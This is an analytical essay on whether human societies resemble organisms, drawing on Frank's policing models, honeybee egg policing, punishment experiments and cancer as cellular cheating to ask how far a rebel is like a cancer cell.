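A group need not be an organism all the time. When a honeybee colony reproduces, the young queens fight to the death, and the colony becomes harmonious only after one has won. Díaz‐Muñoz and colleagues therefore ask when a group acts as an organism, as well as whether it is one. The psychologist Selin Kesebir asks this about people. Kesebir (2011), in *The Superorganism Account of Human Sociality*, lists five properties of superorganisms:

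1. Mechanisms that integrate the individual units.
2. Mechanisms that produce unity of action.
3. Little heritable variation within the group.
4. A common fate.
5. Mechanisms that resolve conflicts of interest in the group's favour.

She concludes that people can display all five "partly and flexibly". Her slides for a 2019 talk, *Psychological and Sociological Pre-Adaptations of Humans to the Transition to Superorganisms*, give examples of each.

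Human groups meet the first condition more securely than the others. Language lets people plan, make commitments and spread reputations, and no other animal has anything as powerful. Dancing or drilling in time also produces a strong feeling of unity, though this presumably fades after the activity ends. But symbols that unite people, such as a flag or an accent, also divide them by marking who is outside the group.

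People achieve unity of action when they share a goal, identify with a group or defer to a leader they respect. That group may be much smaller than the society and may oppose it. Kesebir cites a 1967 study of Black college students in the American South. Their feelings about the treatment of Black Americans in general were a better predictor of whether they joined the civil rights movement than discontent with their own lives. The students who joined were acting for a collective, and many white Southerners regarded them as rebels. Cancer cells have no comparable loyalty to one another, so this example also counts against premise 2.

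Human groups fail the third condition if it refers to genes. People migrate and marry outsiders, and relatedness within a nation is far lower than in an ant colony. Copies of one digital mind, which Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala discuss on the forum LessWrong, would be much more alike. Culture does make the members of a human group behave more similarly. In one experiment that Kesebir describes, psychology students gave in to group pressure 58% of the time when the others were psychology students, but only 8% when the others were students of ancient history. The pressure depended on people seeing themselves as members of the same group.

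People in a society also share their fate only in part, because one family can flourish while its neighbours die out. Food sharing and monogamy reduce this inequality, and in experiments people will spend their own money to make other people's shares more equal. War makes people share their fate much more fully, at least if defeat would harm them in the same way.

As for the fifth condition, guilt and shame deter people from cheating, and anger moves others to punish it. Disapproval or exclusion can restrain a cheater with little burden on those who impose it. All human groups have such mechanisms, but conflicts persist, and the mechanisms may serve a faction as easily as the whole society.

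Kesebir argues that these properties emerge under external threat and weaken in times of peace and plenty. President George W. Bush's approval rating rose from 51% at the beginning of September 2001 to 90% at the end of the month, after the attacks of 11 September, then fell over the following years. Approval of a leader is only a rough sign of unity, but the episode shows that a population can rally quickly and that its unity is hard to sustain.

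This flexibility distinguishes human groups from bodies. Díaz‐Muñoz and colleagues observe that the most integrated living things generally depend little on context. A liver works for the body whether or not the body faces an outside threat. If a society resembles an organism mainly when it is under threat, a government that relies on the resemblance has a reason to keep its people frightened.

### Families, migrants and shared culture

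Citizens can leave a society, and outsiders can join it. In *What is a society?*, the biologist Mark Moffett points out that people have many affiliations within and between societies, and that societies have absorbed diverse populations. A woman may be a Catholic, a nurse, a union member and a Canadian, whereas a cell belongs to only one body. Carmel accepts this as a basic difference from biological transitions, and also reports an objection by the biologist Stephen Stearns, who argued that cultural evolution once favoured cooperation within groups but does so less as people divide their loyalties among many groups.

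People also have children of their own. In the biological transitions that Carmel examined, the first specialisation was reproductive, with some cells or insects breeding while the rest worked. This division appeared in groups of a few hundred, but human societies have passed a billion members without it.

Under Queller and Strassmann's definition, partners that reproduce separately can still form a single organism, and some partnerships between species qualify. The bobtail squid, for example, lives with bacteria that give it light, but its offspring have to acquire their own. Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, descend from bacteria unrelated to their hosts. Queller distinguishes "fraternal" unions of relatives, where kinship controls conflict, from "egalitarian" unions of unlike partners, where mutual dependence does.

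A defender of premise 1 could therefore compare citizens to partners in an egalitarian union rather than to clone-mates. This comparison is better, but it supports a different policy. Partners of different kinds stay together because each gets something it needs, as Menenius told the plebeians in his fable of the belly. The comparison therefore gives a society reason to check that its members still benefit from belonging before it treats their discontent as a disease.

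The other reply is that culture makes the members of a group alike even though their genes differ. Children learn the language, skills and norms of those around them, which Kesebir treats as a second system of inheritance. Migrants can also become more like the rest of the group by learning its norms, even though they can't acquire its genes. Differences between groups may then become large compared with those inside them, which allows selection to favour groups with cooperative customs.

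This reply works better for variation than for reproduction. Unlike a liver cell, whose genes are passed on through the germ line, a soldier who dies for people who speak his language does not pass on his genes through their children. His example may pass on his values, but only if the survivors choose to adopt them. As Carmel notes, culture also spreads between non-kin, so it can change far faster than genes. Within a few years, a dissident can persuade her neighbours to abandon the norm she broke.

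## Policing within groups of animals and people

Citizens have little kinship to unite them, but a group can also restrain its members by policing them, either by removing the gain from cheating or by removing the cheater. A member that cannot get ahead of its neighbours can do better only when the whole group does better. Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, ranks this effect alongside kinship as the second major force in the evolution of cooperation.

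Policing itself needs an explanation, though, because the members who do it bear the effort while everyone in the group benefits, including those who do nothing.

### Frank's model of mutual policing

The biologist Steven Frank offered an explanation in a short model, published as *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups* (1995). Each member of a group inherits two traits. Its selfishness, *z*ᵢ, is its tendency to grab a larger share of the group's resources. Its policing, *a*ᵢ, is the effort it puts into stopping others from doing so. The plain letters *z* and *a* are the group's averages, and *c* is the cost of policing. An individual's fitness is

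(*a* − *ca*ᵢ + (1 − *a*)*z*ᵢ/*z*) × (1 − (1 − *a*)*z*)

The first bracket is the individual's share. Members divide a fraction *a* of the resources equally and compete for the rest, which they receive in proportion to their selfishness. The individual's own policing subtracts *ca*ᵢ from its share. The second bracket is the group's output, which falls as unpoliced selfishness rises.

Relatedness, *r*, here counts an individual as part of its own group, so a group of four strangers has an *r* of 1/4 rather than 0. When a gene makes its carrier slightly more selfish, or slightly more inclined to police, the group's average for that trait rises by *r* times the carrier's increase.

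Suppose nobody polices. Fitness is then (*z*ᵢ/*z*) × (1 − *z*). A gene that adds a small amount *δ* to its carrier's selfishness increases the carrier's share by a proportion *δ*/*z*. But the group's average selfishness rises by *rδ*, which takes back *rδ*/*z* of that gain and cuts the group's output by a proportion *rδ*/(1 − *z*). Selfishness stops rising when the net gain in share equals the loss of output:

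(1 − *r*)/*z* = *r*/(1 − *z*), which gives *z* = 1 − *r*

The group's output, 1 − *z*, is then equal to *r*.

Now let a gene for a small amount of policing, *δ*, appear in this population. Its carrier gives up *cδ* of its share of an output of *r*, so it loses *cδr*. The group's average policing rises by *rδ*, which saves *rδz* of output, or *rδ*(1 − *r*). Policing spreads when the gain is larger than the loss:

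*r*(1 − *r*) > *cr*, or *r* < 1 − *c*

At *r* = 0.5, selfishness settles at 0.5 and halves what the group could have produced. Policing then spreads if *c* is below 0.5. The table shows the gains and losses per unit of policing for this group and two others when *c* is 0.2.

| *r* | Selfishness without policing | Group output | Gain | Loss | Does policing spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.02 | Yes |
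| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.18 | No |

The gain from policing is the same at a relatedness of 0.1 as at 0.9. The less related group has far more selfishness to suppress, but a gene for policing does less to change the group's average level of policing. The losses differ because an individual that polices gives up a fraction of its share, and that share is nine times as large in the closely related group. Low relatedness therefore favours policing, since members of a group that is doing so badly have little to lose.

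In Frank's model, policing spreads most easily in groups whose members are least related, and so least like the cloned cells of a body. Having many police therefore doesn't by itself make a society more like an organism.

Once policing is common, selfishness may rise or fall. In the 2003 version of the model, which has the same threshold, Frank adds a penalty for being competitive. If the penalty is zero, members respond to policing by competing harder, because part of their effort now goes into evading it. Frank compares them to deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure is harmless at depth but makes them explode at the surface. If policing suddenly stopped, such a group would do worse than one that had never been policed. If the penalty is large, strict policing makes competing a waste of effort, and selfishness declines.

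### Why near-clones still need policing

The model predicts no selfishness and no policing at *r* = 1, yet bodies police their cells constantly. The prediction assumes that selfishness has settled at the level selection favours, but mutation keeps producing new cheaters during an animal's life. A cell with a *TP53* mutation has almost the same genes as its neighbours but differs in one that affects its behaviour.

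The same equation can allow for this. Suppose mutation keeps average selfishness at 0.01 in a group where *r* is 1. A unit of policing then saves 0.01 of output and uses up 0.99*c*, so policing is worthwhile if *c* is below about 0.01. This limit assumes that damage is proportional to the number of cheaters. But a single lineage of cancer cells can kill the whole animal, so a body can benefit from policing that uses up considerably more.

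Aktipis argues that every large cooperative system, even one whose members are genetically identical, needs several overlapping layers of suppression. Frank also counts the early separation of germ line and soma as a kind of policing, although it doesn't punish any cell.

### Honeybee workers as police

Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they have ovaries. In bees, ants and wasps, an unfertilised egg develops into a male, so a honeybee worker can still have sons. But in honeybee colonies with a queen, only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son.

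Kinship alone doesn't explain this restraint. On the scale that Ratnieks and Visscher used in 1989, a worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own son and 0.25 to her brother, the queen's son. Her relatedness to another worker's son is 0.375 if the two workers have the same father and 0.125 if they don't. When a queen has mated with *n* males in equal measure, 1/*n* of the other workers are full sisters, and the average is

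0.375/*n* + 0.125(1 − 1/*n*) = 0.125 + 0.25/*n*

A worker's average relatedness to her sisters' sons is 0.375 if the queen has mated with one male, 0.25 if she has mated with two, and 0.15 if she has mated with ten. A worker's relatedness to her brothers, the queen's sons, is always 0.25. So if the queen has mated with more than two males, a worker passes on more copies of her genes when the colony raises the queen's sons instead of her sisters' sons. Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males. Each worker would do best by laying eggs herself and destroying those of the other workers.

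Ratnieks and Visscher tested whether worker bees destroy worker-laid eggs, as Ratnieks describes in *Male Production*, a set of lecture slides. They took queen-laid eggs from colonies with a queen and worker-laid eggs from colonies without one, then used forceps to move both kinds into neighbouring cells of the type in which bees rear males. They put this comb into another hive, behind a grid that kept the queen out, and checked it at intervals. Within an hour, many of the worker-laid eggs were gone, while queen-laid eggs remained. All 15 colonies tested discriminated against the worker-laid eggs.

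In experiments of this kind, workers removed about 98% of worker-laid eggs but also about half of the queen-laid ones. Much of that error came from researchers handling the eggs. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* reports that when researchers left the queen's eggs where she had laid them, workers removed only 9.6% of those in male cells and 4.1% of those in worker cells over two days. The queen also laid a replacement in most of the emptied cells within three days. These mistakes do fairly little harm because a queen can easily lay another egg.

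### Comparing species

If relatedness explains worker policing, policing should be more common in species whose queens mate with several males. Tom Wenseleers and Ratnieks tested this in 2006 with data on 109 species of ants, bees and wasps. They found worker policing in all seven species they could assess where workers are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, but in only 7 of 34 where they are not. Workers' sons made up an average of 0.14% of males in 15 species where workers are more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14% in 75 species where they are more closely related to other workers' sons. The pattern held after they accounted for similarities between related species.

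Not everyone accepted that relatedness was the main cause. Hammond and Keller's *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (2004), an earlier analysis of 50 species, found no effect of relatedness on whether males were workers' sons. Relatedness also makes it hard to explain why workers police one another in the European hornet, *Vespa crabro*, whose queens mate only once. The larger comparison contradicts the claim that relatedness has no effect, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained. Workers might also destroy eggs because a colony gets less done when many of its workers lay them.

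In *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate what fraction of workers would lay eggs if nobody stopped them. Laying workers do no other work, so the colony would collapse if every worker laid. In a large colony the predicted fraction is (1 − *R*)/(1 + *R*), where *R* is the relatedness between workers. This is 14% if the queen has mated once, when *R* is 0.75, and 54% for honeybees, when *R* is about 0.3. About 40% of workers lay in honeybee colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing, compared with between 0.01% and 0.1% in colonies with a queen.

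A colony without a queen is also about to die, so policing is not the only thing that has changed. But a comparison of nine wasp species and the honeybee supports the same conclusion, because fewer workers lay eggs in species where policing destroys a larger share of those eggs. Ten species provide only modest evidence, but they suggest that policing deters workers from laying, over evolutionary time even if not within one worker's life.

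Honeybees seem to support the argument about rebels only in part. The colony is close to being a single organism, and its members suppress cheating very effectively, but when a worker lays an egg, other workers eat it and leave her alive. She gains nothing from cheating and can go back to work. Some other insects are harsher. In certain ants, nestmates attack a laying worker until her ovaries shrink, and in *Melipona* bees the workers kill surplus young queens, which can neither work nor found a colony alone.

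It is also doubtful whether honeybee policing began as a service to the colony. Frank points out that the habit of eating other workers' eggs can spread through relatedness alone, because it replaces nephews with more closely related brothers, even if the colony raises no more young. Workers who stop laying might put that effort into the colony instead, but nobody had shown this when Frank was writing. Effective suppression can therefore exist because it benefits the individuals that carry it out, whether or not it benefits the group.

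### The parliament of genes

Policing also occurs within the genome. People and most other animals carry two copies of each chromosome, and each egg or sperm receives one of the two. Meiosis, the process that distributes them, normally gives each copy a 50% chance of being included. Some genes, however, get into more than half of the eggs or sperm, which biologists call meiotic drive.

Suppose an animal would normally have ten offspring, and each of its gene copies would reach five of them on average. A driving gene kills sperm that lack it. This cuts the number of offspring to eight but puts the driver into 90% of them, so it reaches 7.2. A gene on a different chromosome still has a 50% chance of reaching each offspring, so it now reaches only four. If a mutation on that chromosome disables the driver, the gene reaches five again. Almost every gene in the animal is in the same position,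 and any of them might mutate in a way that suppresses the driver.

The biologist Egbert Leigh wrote in 1977 that the genome behaves "as if we had to do with a parliament of genes", which prevents a few genes from benefiting at the expense of the rest. Some genes benefit from drive, meaning they are passed to more than their usual share of offspring. The majority prevails over them, without deliberation or voting, because a suppressor can arise at many more places in the genome than benefit from drive.

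Thomas Scott and Stuart West examined the idea mathematically in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (2019). They found that the more a selfish gene harms the organism, the more likely suppressors are to spread, and the faster they spread. Selection on the selfish gene tends to increase its effect, which makes suppression more likely. A gene that does only slight damage may escape suppression. These results from models show why suppression should usually succeed, but not how often it has succeeded in real genomes.

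Suppression leaves a driver intact but returns it to the same 50% chance as its rival of being passed to each offspring. Frank compares fair meiosis to John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what position they will have in it. Under fair meiosis, a gene cannot influence which offspring it gets into, so it can do better only if the animal has more offspring.

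### Punishment among people

Human groups consist largely of non-relatives, so anyone who punishes a cheat usually needs some other return. Frank's 2003 paper includes a model of ostracism in which this return comes later. Members interact once, cooperators can then pay to expel or kill selfish members, and those who remain interact again. Starting from a population with no policing, it spreads if

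*c* < *K*(*d* − *r*)/(1 − *d*)

where *d* is the cost of cooperating and *K* is the importance of the second period compared with the first. For four strangers, with *d* at 0.5 and *K* at 1, *c* has to be below 0.5. If the group has no future together, *K* is zero and ostracism never spreads.

In *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested how people treat others they will not meet again. They put 240 students into anonymous groups of four and changed the groups after every round so that no two students met twice. Each student received 20 units of money per round, and every unit a student put into a common project paid 0.4 units to each of the four members. If all four gave everything, each finished the round with 32 units. But if one student gave nothing while the others gave everything, that student finished with 44 units and the other three with 24 each.

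In some rounds, students could see what the others had contributed and pay to punish them. Each unit spent on punishment took three from its target. A selfish player would never punish anyone, because other people would get the benefit if the target behaved better. Most students punished someone anyway, and in about three-quarters of cases an above-average contributor punished a below-average one. Contributions rose when students could punish each other and fell when they couldn't.

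Ratnieks and Wenseleers suggest that people punish strangers in the laboratory because in ordinary life they seldom deal with someone anonymously and only once. A habit of punishing cheats is useful when you will meet them again. The experiment shows that people will enforce cooperation at their own expense, but it cannot establish how the habit arose. Outside the laboratory, a comparison of 15 small-scale societies found more cooperation where people were more willing to punish those who did not cooperate.

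Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter then ran a similar game in 16 cities around the world and published the results as *Antisocial punishment across societies* (2008). In some cities participants punished almost nobody except low contributors, but in others they punished high contributors just as much, and in some of these the option to punish did not raise cooperation. This antisocial punishment was more common in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of things like tax evasion. Groups stayed together for ten rounds in this version, so some of the antisocial punishment may have been revenge by people punished earlier.

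The punishers could see exactly how much each student had given, so a student who lost money for giving 20 units was not a false positive in the usual sense, and better detection would not have protected her. A society that wants to suppress its cheats also has to consider what its punishers are trying to achieve.

### Who polices the police

Policing creates a new way to cheat. Someone who cooperates but leaves the punishing to others benefits from the same order with less effort. Theorists call this second-order defection. Punishing people who don't punish only recreates the problem, because people can leave that punishing to others too. Frank thinks the problem has a partial solution, because groups that do some policing are more productive than groups that do none. This advantage is large among close relatives and small in large groups of strangers.

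Animals that police others can also abuse their position. In some insect species, the workers that eat other workers' eggs also lay their own, so they are removing competitors as much as enforcing a rule. When a subordinate female meerkat is pregnant at the same time as the dominant female, the dominant female attacks her and temporarily drives her out of the group, though no group member does this to the dominant female. The eviction usually makes the subordinate lose her litter.

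Policing power tends to concentrate. When Frank (1996) allowed group members to differ in strength or resources, small differences between them led to large differences in who did the policing, because the same effort takes a smaller fraction of what a strong individual has. Suppose *r* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.6, so that an average member gains nothing by policing. A member with 25% more resources has an effective *c* of 0.6/1.25, or 0.48, just below the threshold. The strongest members may do all the policing, even though they began only slightly ahead.

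In large honeybee colonies, the workers police one another instead of depending on one powerful individual. A single queen could not inspect the eggs of 50,000 workers, but the workers can inspect one another's eggs, and each has the same reason to do it. In species with small colonies, such as bumblebees, the queen does much of the policing herself, and her workers sometimes kill her.

People can give different groups power over each other, as Rome's plebeians did when they won their tribunes, or they can leave. In Aktipis's computer model, agents played a repeated game in which they could cooperate with a partner or exploit it. Agents that always cooperated, but left any partner that exploited them, did better than agents using any other strategy she included, without punishing anyone. Exploiters came out ahead only when new partners were easy to find. In a real society, the option to leave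 also limits what the police can do, because people who suffer under them can take their work elsewhere, unless the police can also stop them from leaving.

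## Cancer as the breakdown of cooperation among cells

Bees eat the eggs of nestmates that cheat, and people fine or avoid those who keep their money to themselves. Premise 2 is that a rebel is relevantly like another kind of cheater, the cancer cell. To judge this premise, we need to know how a cancer cell arises, what it does to the cells around it, and how much of the fault, if any, lies in the cell itself.

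### How a mutant lineage becomes a tumour

Most solid tumours probably descend from a single altered cell. In a healthy tissue with a steady number of dividing cells, each one leaves an average of one dividing cell after every round of division. Suppose a mutation makes one cell slightly better at dividing or surviving, so that each cell in its lineage leaves an average of 1.05. Most such lineages die out by chance while they are still tiny, but one that grew steadily at this rate would have about 130 cells after 100 rounds, 17,000 after 200 and a million after about 280.

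As a clone of mutant cells grows, a second mutation becomes likely. If a given gene mutates once in a million divisions, a single cell has a one-in-a-million chance of acquiring a mutation in that gene when it next divides, but a clone of a million cells will acquire about one, on average, when all its cells divide. If this mutation adds another advantage, its carriers outgrow the rest of the clone and the cycle repeats, a process biologists call clonal evolution. Some mutations disable DNA repair, which makes later ones more frequent.

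Capp, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells*, explain that bodies slow this process by keeping mutations rare and by reducing the advantage a mutant cell can gain. Cancer develops when these controls fail.

Aktipis and colleagues define a growth as cancer once its cells break through the membrane beneath their tissue or settle elsewhere in the body. Computer models suggest that cheating may drive this step. Cells that use up local supplies damage their surroundings, and selection then favours mutants that can move. Because mobile cells leave the damage behind, their movement may in turn favour more cheating.

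Capp and colleagues estimate that tumour lineages evolve for a few decades at most, or from hundreds to a few thousand cell generations, because nearly all tumours die with the patient. That is too short for many complex new abilities to arise by mutation and selection. They propose that tumour cells largely reuse abilities already present in the genome.

### Five rules that cancer cells break

Aktipis and colleagues identify five kinds of cooperation that a multicellular body needs, which they call the five foundations of multicellularity. Cancer can violate each of them.

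| Foundation | Healthy cells | Cancer cells |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on proliferation | Most divide only when outside signals permit it | Divide without those signals, or despite signals to stop |
| Controlled death | Damaged or surplus cells destroy themselves | Survive when they would normally die |
| Division of labour | Mature into types with particular functions | Stay immature or lose their function |
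| Resource allocation | Share the oxygen and nutrients that blood vessels deliver | Take up extra glucose and make new vessels grow towards them |
| Care of the shared environment | Maintain the protein mesh between cells | Break down the mesh and make their surroundings acidic |

Aktipis and colleagues call breaches of the first two rules demographic cheating, because they increase the number of cells. Breaches of the other three are economic cheating, which changes the conditions in which cells live. They also suggest that the loss of division of labour is a missing "hallmark" of cancer. The standard list of hallmarks has no separate entry for it, although pathologists grade tumours partly by how far the cells have lost their specialised form.

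In Scientific American, Aktipis goes further and writes that "cheating is not merely a metaphor for cancer". This is fair, because cheating in this sense requires no intention. Doctors can measure several of the breaches, for example with a PET scan that shows how much glucose a tumour takes up.

But "rule" has a narrower meaning here than in politics. The rules for cells are patterns of behaviour that spread because they helped whole animals survive and reproduce, so a cell that breaks one usually threatens the body. A law may serve the whole society or only the people who wrote it, so we have to examine the law to tell whether someone who breaks it threatens society.

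### Cancer-like growths in other organisms

Complex multicellular bodies have evolved at least seven times, in animals, plants, fungi and several groups of algae. If cancer is a breakdown of the cooperation that bodies depend on, something like it should appear in all of these lineages. Aktipis and colleagues tested this by reviewing published reports, counting abnormal growths as well as cancers that invade or spread.

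Cancer-like growths have been found in every major branch of multicellular life, though not in every group within each branch. Some corals develop smooth white tumours that destroy their normal structure and reduce their fertility. In one Philippine survey, 39% of massive *Porites* corals had them. Mutant *Schizophyllum* fungi form shapeless mounds up to ten times the size of a normal fruiting body. Saguaro cacti grow broad crests, probably from mutations at their growing tips.

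All the reported cancer-like growths showed signs of excess cell division or survival and of a loss of specialisation. Aktipis and colleagues conclude that cheating over resources or the shared environment has been documented only in animals and plants. This seems hard to reconcile with their own descriptions of a mould that invades neighbouring colonies and of spreading, ulcerated galls in red algae, which they interpret as damage to the shared environment.

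The survey is good evidence that complex bodies are widely vulnerable, but weaker evidence that cheating is the cause in each case. The reviewers often inferred the type of cheating from a growth's appearance, without measuring whether its cells had gained an advantage. Bacteria, insects or fungi cause many of the galls, so some of these cells may be victims of a parasite. Researchers have also studied animals far more than other organisms, so the lack of reports from sponges or comb jellies may only mean that few people have looked.

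The harm also varies between species. A crested cactus may flower poorly and catch diseases more easily, but gardeners prize the crests. Plant tumours rarely spread because rigid walls hold the cells in place, so the kind of breach that can kill a mammal may only disfigure a cactus. Anyone who compares a rebel to a cancer cell therefore also has to show that the society is as vulnerable as a mammal.

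### Cancer as a failed social contract

In *Cancer, collapse, and the politics of somatic evolution* (2026), the French cancer researcher Michel Salzet compares the constraints on cells to a social contract, in which cells give up the freedom to multiply and receive shared resources and protection. Checkpoints inside each cell halt division when the cell's DNA is damaged, while immune cells and tissue structure remove or confine deviant cells. Development also limits which cells can divide, and where.

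On this reading, the contract fails gradually. A mutation may disable a checkpoint, chronic inflammation may create a place where deviant cells thrive, and a tumour cell may lose surface molecules that would expose it to immune attack. Each change weakens the penalty for cheating, until cells can cheat and still prosper. The tumour then becomes what Salzet calls a "rogue society", with its own hierarchy and division of resources.

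Salzet applies this to cancer treatment. Doctors often give the highest dose of a drug that the patient can tolerate, which kills the sensitive cells and leaves any resistant ones free to take over. Adaptive therapy uses just enough to keep the tumour small, so that sensitive cells survive and compete with the resistant ones. Scientific American reports that in early trials on aggressive prostate cancer, adaptive therapy controlled tumours for at least 34 months, compared with an average of about 13 under standard treatment. Those trials were still under way in 2021, but they suggest that killing as many cancer cells as possible isn't always the best policy, even in a body.

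Salzet offers the comparison as a way to organise known facts, not as a formal model, and says that cells have no intentions and do not negotiate. He still thinks that human societies show the same logic, because cooperation can break down when nobody enforces it. His example is countries that are tempted to neglect their climate commitments.

That much is reasonable, and the experiments on punishment among students support it. But the lack of negotiation is a serious problem for anyone who applies the idea to rebels. Hobbes, whom Salzet cites, used the contract to explain why people *ought* to obey, and he held that this duty ends when the sovereign can no longer protect them. A cell has agreed to nothing and never had a duty to obey, so in biology "contract" refers only to the constraints and their effects.

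### Cooperation and free-riding inside tumours

Cells that stop cooperating with the body may start to cooperate with one another. For example, some tumour cells secrete VEGF, a protein that makes blood vessels grow. The new vessels also feed neighbouring tumour cells that do not secrete it. VEGF is thus a public good, like the common project in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. A cell that benefits from VEGF without producing it is a free rider.

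Free riders save the energy needed to make VEGF, so they may outgrow the producers until the whole tumour runs short of blood. Producers can persist, however, if making VEGF benefits a cell more when few others make it. Where VEGF is scarce, a cell that makes some may greatly improve its own blood supply, but where it is plentiful, making more adds little. Selection then maintains a mixture of producers and free riders.

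In other experiments, different types of tumour cell depended on one another. In one breast cancer model, a tumour grew fully only if it contained two types of cell, one of which needed a growth signal that the other secreted. In a mouse model of lung cancer, two types of cell spread to other organs only when they grew together. Scientific American cites a study in which clusters of tumour cells in the blood were 23 to 50 times as likely as single cells to start a new tumour.

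Capp and colleagues warn that some of these cases may not be cooperation in the strict sense, in which a behaviour evolves at least partly because it benefits another individual. Two cells may simply feed on each other's waste. Kinship could explain some of the rest. Neighbouring tumour cells are often close relatives, so by Hamilton's rule selection can favour a cell that produces a growth factor even if this reduces its own reproduction. As the clones diverge and mix, relatedness falls and cells that use the growth factor without producing it gain more of an advantage.

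A cancer cell is therefore a poor model for a lone rebel. A mature tumour is more like a faction in which some members cooperate and others cheat. This also weakens the earlier contrast with the students who joined the civil rights movement, since tumour cells, like the students, may help others in their group. Unlike the cells, the students knew what their group was for and could decide whether to support it.

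### Cancer as a failure of relations between cells

In the account so far, cancer begins with a change inside one cell. Bukkuri and Adler (2024) argue in *Of criminals and cancer* that this is only half of the explanation, because a cell's behaviour also depends on how it communicates with its neighbours. They accept that mutations matter, but point to cancer cells that return to normal behaviour when their surroundings change.

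In *Normal genetically mosaic mice produced from malignant teratocarcinoma cells*, Mintz and Illmensee (1975) took cells from a tumour they had kept growing in mice for eight years and injected them into very early mouse embryos. The embryos carried different genetic markers, so they could trace the tumour cells' descendants. They obtained 93 live, normal mice. Of the first 14 they analysed, three had cells descended from the tumour in many healthy, working tissues.

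*Tinkering with genes and embryos*, a history of genetically modified mice, notes that Illmensee later faced allegations of fraud over his claim to have cloned three mice in 1981. The cloning was separate work, and the central result doesn't depend on Illmensee alone, since another group reported in 1975 that cultured cells of the same kind could take part in normal development.

Mintz and Illmensee's result may not apply to most cancers, because the cells they injected came from a teratocarcinoma with a normal number of chromosomes. The 2024 review *The origins of human pluripotent stem cells* explains that such tumours arise from germ cells and develop like a caricature of an embryo, so the surroundings Mintz and Illmensee chose suited the cells unusually well. Researchers have also done the reverse, producing these tumours by moving normal mouse embryos to the wrong part of the body. For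 this kind of cancer, location can determine whether cells form a tumour or a mouse, but the cells of a lung tumour in an adult have no comparable place to return to.

Every living cell maintains a voltage across its outer membrane, and the biologist Michael Levin has studied how cells use electrical signals to communicate. In 2013 Brook Chernet and Levin put cancer-promoting genes into frog (*Xenopus*) embryos, and found abnormal voltages at the sites where tumour-like growths later appeared. When they added ion channels or pumps that restored a more normal voltage, fewer growths formed. In an earlier experiment, Levin's group changed the voltage of certain cells without adding any cancer gene, and pigment cells elsewhere in the tadpole multiplied and invaded other tissues. These experiments show that electrical signals can influence tumour-like behaviour, including in distant cells. But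 the growths were induced in tadpoles, and the experiments don't show that restoring a voltage would cure a cancer in an adult human.

Bukkuri and Adler also cite experiments in which filters implanted in mice greatly promoted tumours when the pores were narrower than 0.22 micrometres, but caused none when the pores were wider than 0.45. They infer that the finer filters disrupted communication between cells. This is possible, but long-lasting inflammation around an implant might also damage DNA. They also cite cancers with no known cancer-causing mutation, including some ependymomas, a type of brain tumour. But cells can pass on chemical marks that switch genes on or off, so a lineage of cheaters can inherit its behaviour without a mutation.

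### A model borrowed from criminology

To show how relations between cells might matter, Bukkuri and Adler built a computer model based on social control theory, which holds that ties to other people discourage crime. The model links 1,000 cells in a random network, and 10% of them start out cancerous. Each cancer cell has a deviance score between 0 and 1. At every step a cell may mutate, which turns a normal cell cancerous or makes a cancer cell more deviant. If it doesn't mutate, it may interact with a randomly chosen neighbour. If both cells are cancerous, they usually interact, and the less deviant one becomes more deviant.

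When a cancer cell meets a normal one, the outcome depends on its score:

| Deviance score | Chance that they interact | If so, cancer cell dies | Normal cell turns cancerous | Cancer cell becomes milder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 5% | 0% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| 1 | 4% | 75% | 15% | 10% |

Normal cells kept the cancer in check when each cell had an average of six neighbours, but the cancer spread when the average was two. Higher mutation rates also helped it spread, and both patterns held across 2,560 runs.

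These results show that the idea is coherent, but not that tissues work this way. The modellers chose the probabilities, kept the network fixed and did not fit the model to data from a real cancer. A random network with so few links also leaves some cells with no neighbours, and once such a cell mutates, nothing in the model can restrain it. The results also cannot support social control theory as an account of human crime, because the model's rules came from that theory.

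Bukkuri and Adler suggest that doctors might return some cancers to normal by restoring control from neighbouring cells, and kill any cancers that don't respond. In the model, however, a cancer cell can become milder but never normal again, and the number of cancer cells falls only when normal neighbours kill and replace them. The model therefore only partly supports the idea of reforming rebels by renewing their social ties, because strong ties work partly by removing deviants.

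Medicine provides better evidence that cancer cells can be reformed. Since the 1980s, doctors have treated acute promyelocytic leukaemia with a form of vitamin A that makes the immature cancer cells mature. The treatment's success shows that doctors can make a deviant cell harmless without first killing it. It does not show that broken ties between cells cause cancer, because this cancer has a genetic cause and the drug acts inside the cell.

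### How far a human rebel resembles a cancer cell

"Rebel" covers people who do very different things, and some resemble a cancer cell more closely than others.

| | Who gains from the breach? | What happens to shared resources? | How does it spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer cell | Its own lineage, for a time | It uses them up or damages them | Daughter cells inherit the change |
| Corrupt official | The official | The public loses money | Colleagues copy or join in |
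| Striking worker | Other workers too, if the strike succeeds | Output falls for a time | Workers persuade one another |
| Dissident | Possibly everyone, if she is right | Often nothing | Listeners accept her argument |

The corrupt official is the closest match to a cancer cell. He depends on the institution he exploits, does best when enforcement is weak and may work with other cheats. Unlike a cancer cell, though, he could stop if the risk or the reward changed, and a court can ask him to explain himself. A dissident who gives up her job to oppose a law may not be a cheater in the sense used here, because she gains nothing from breaking the rule.

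Rebels also have reasons for rebelling, whereas a mutation is not a response to how the body has treated the cell, and no concession would stop a tumour from growing. Striking workers can say what would bring them back to work, and their employer can check whether the complaint is true. Some rebels, unlike cancer cells, want to improve the whole society, and dissent is valuable partly because they may be right. Others have plans that would ruin it, and we can tell the two apart only by examining their plans.

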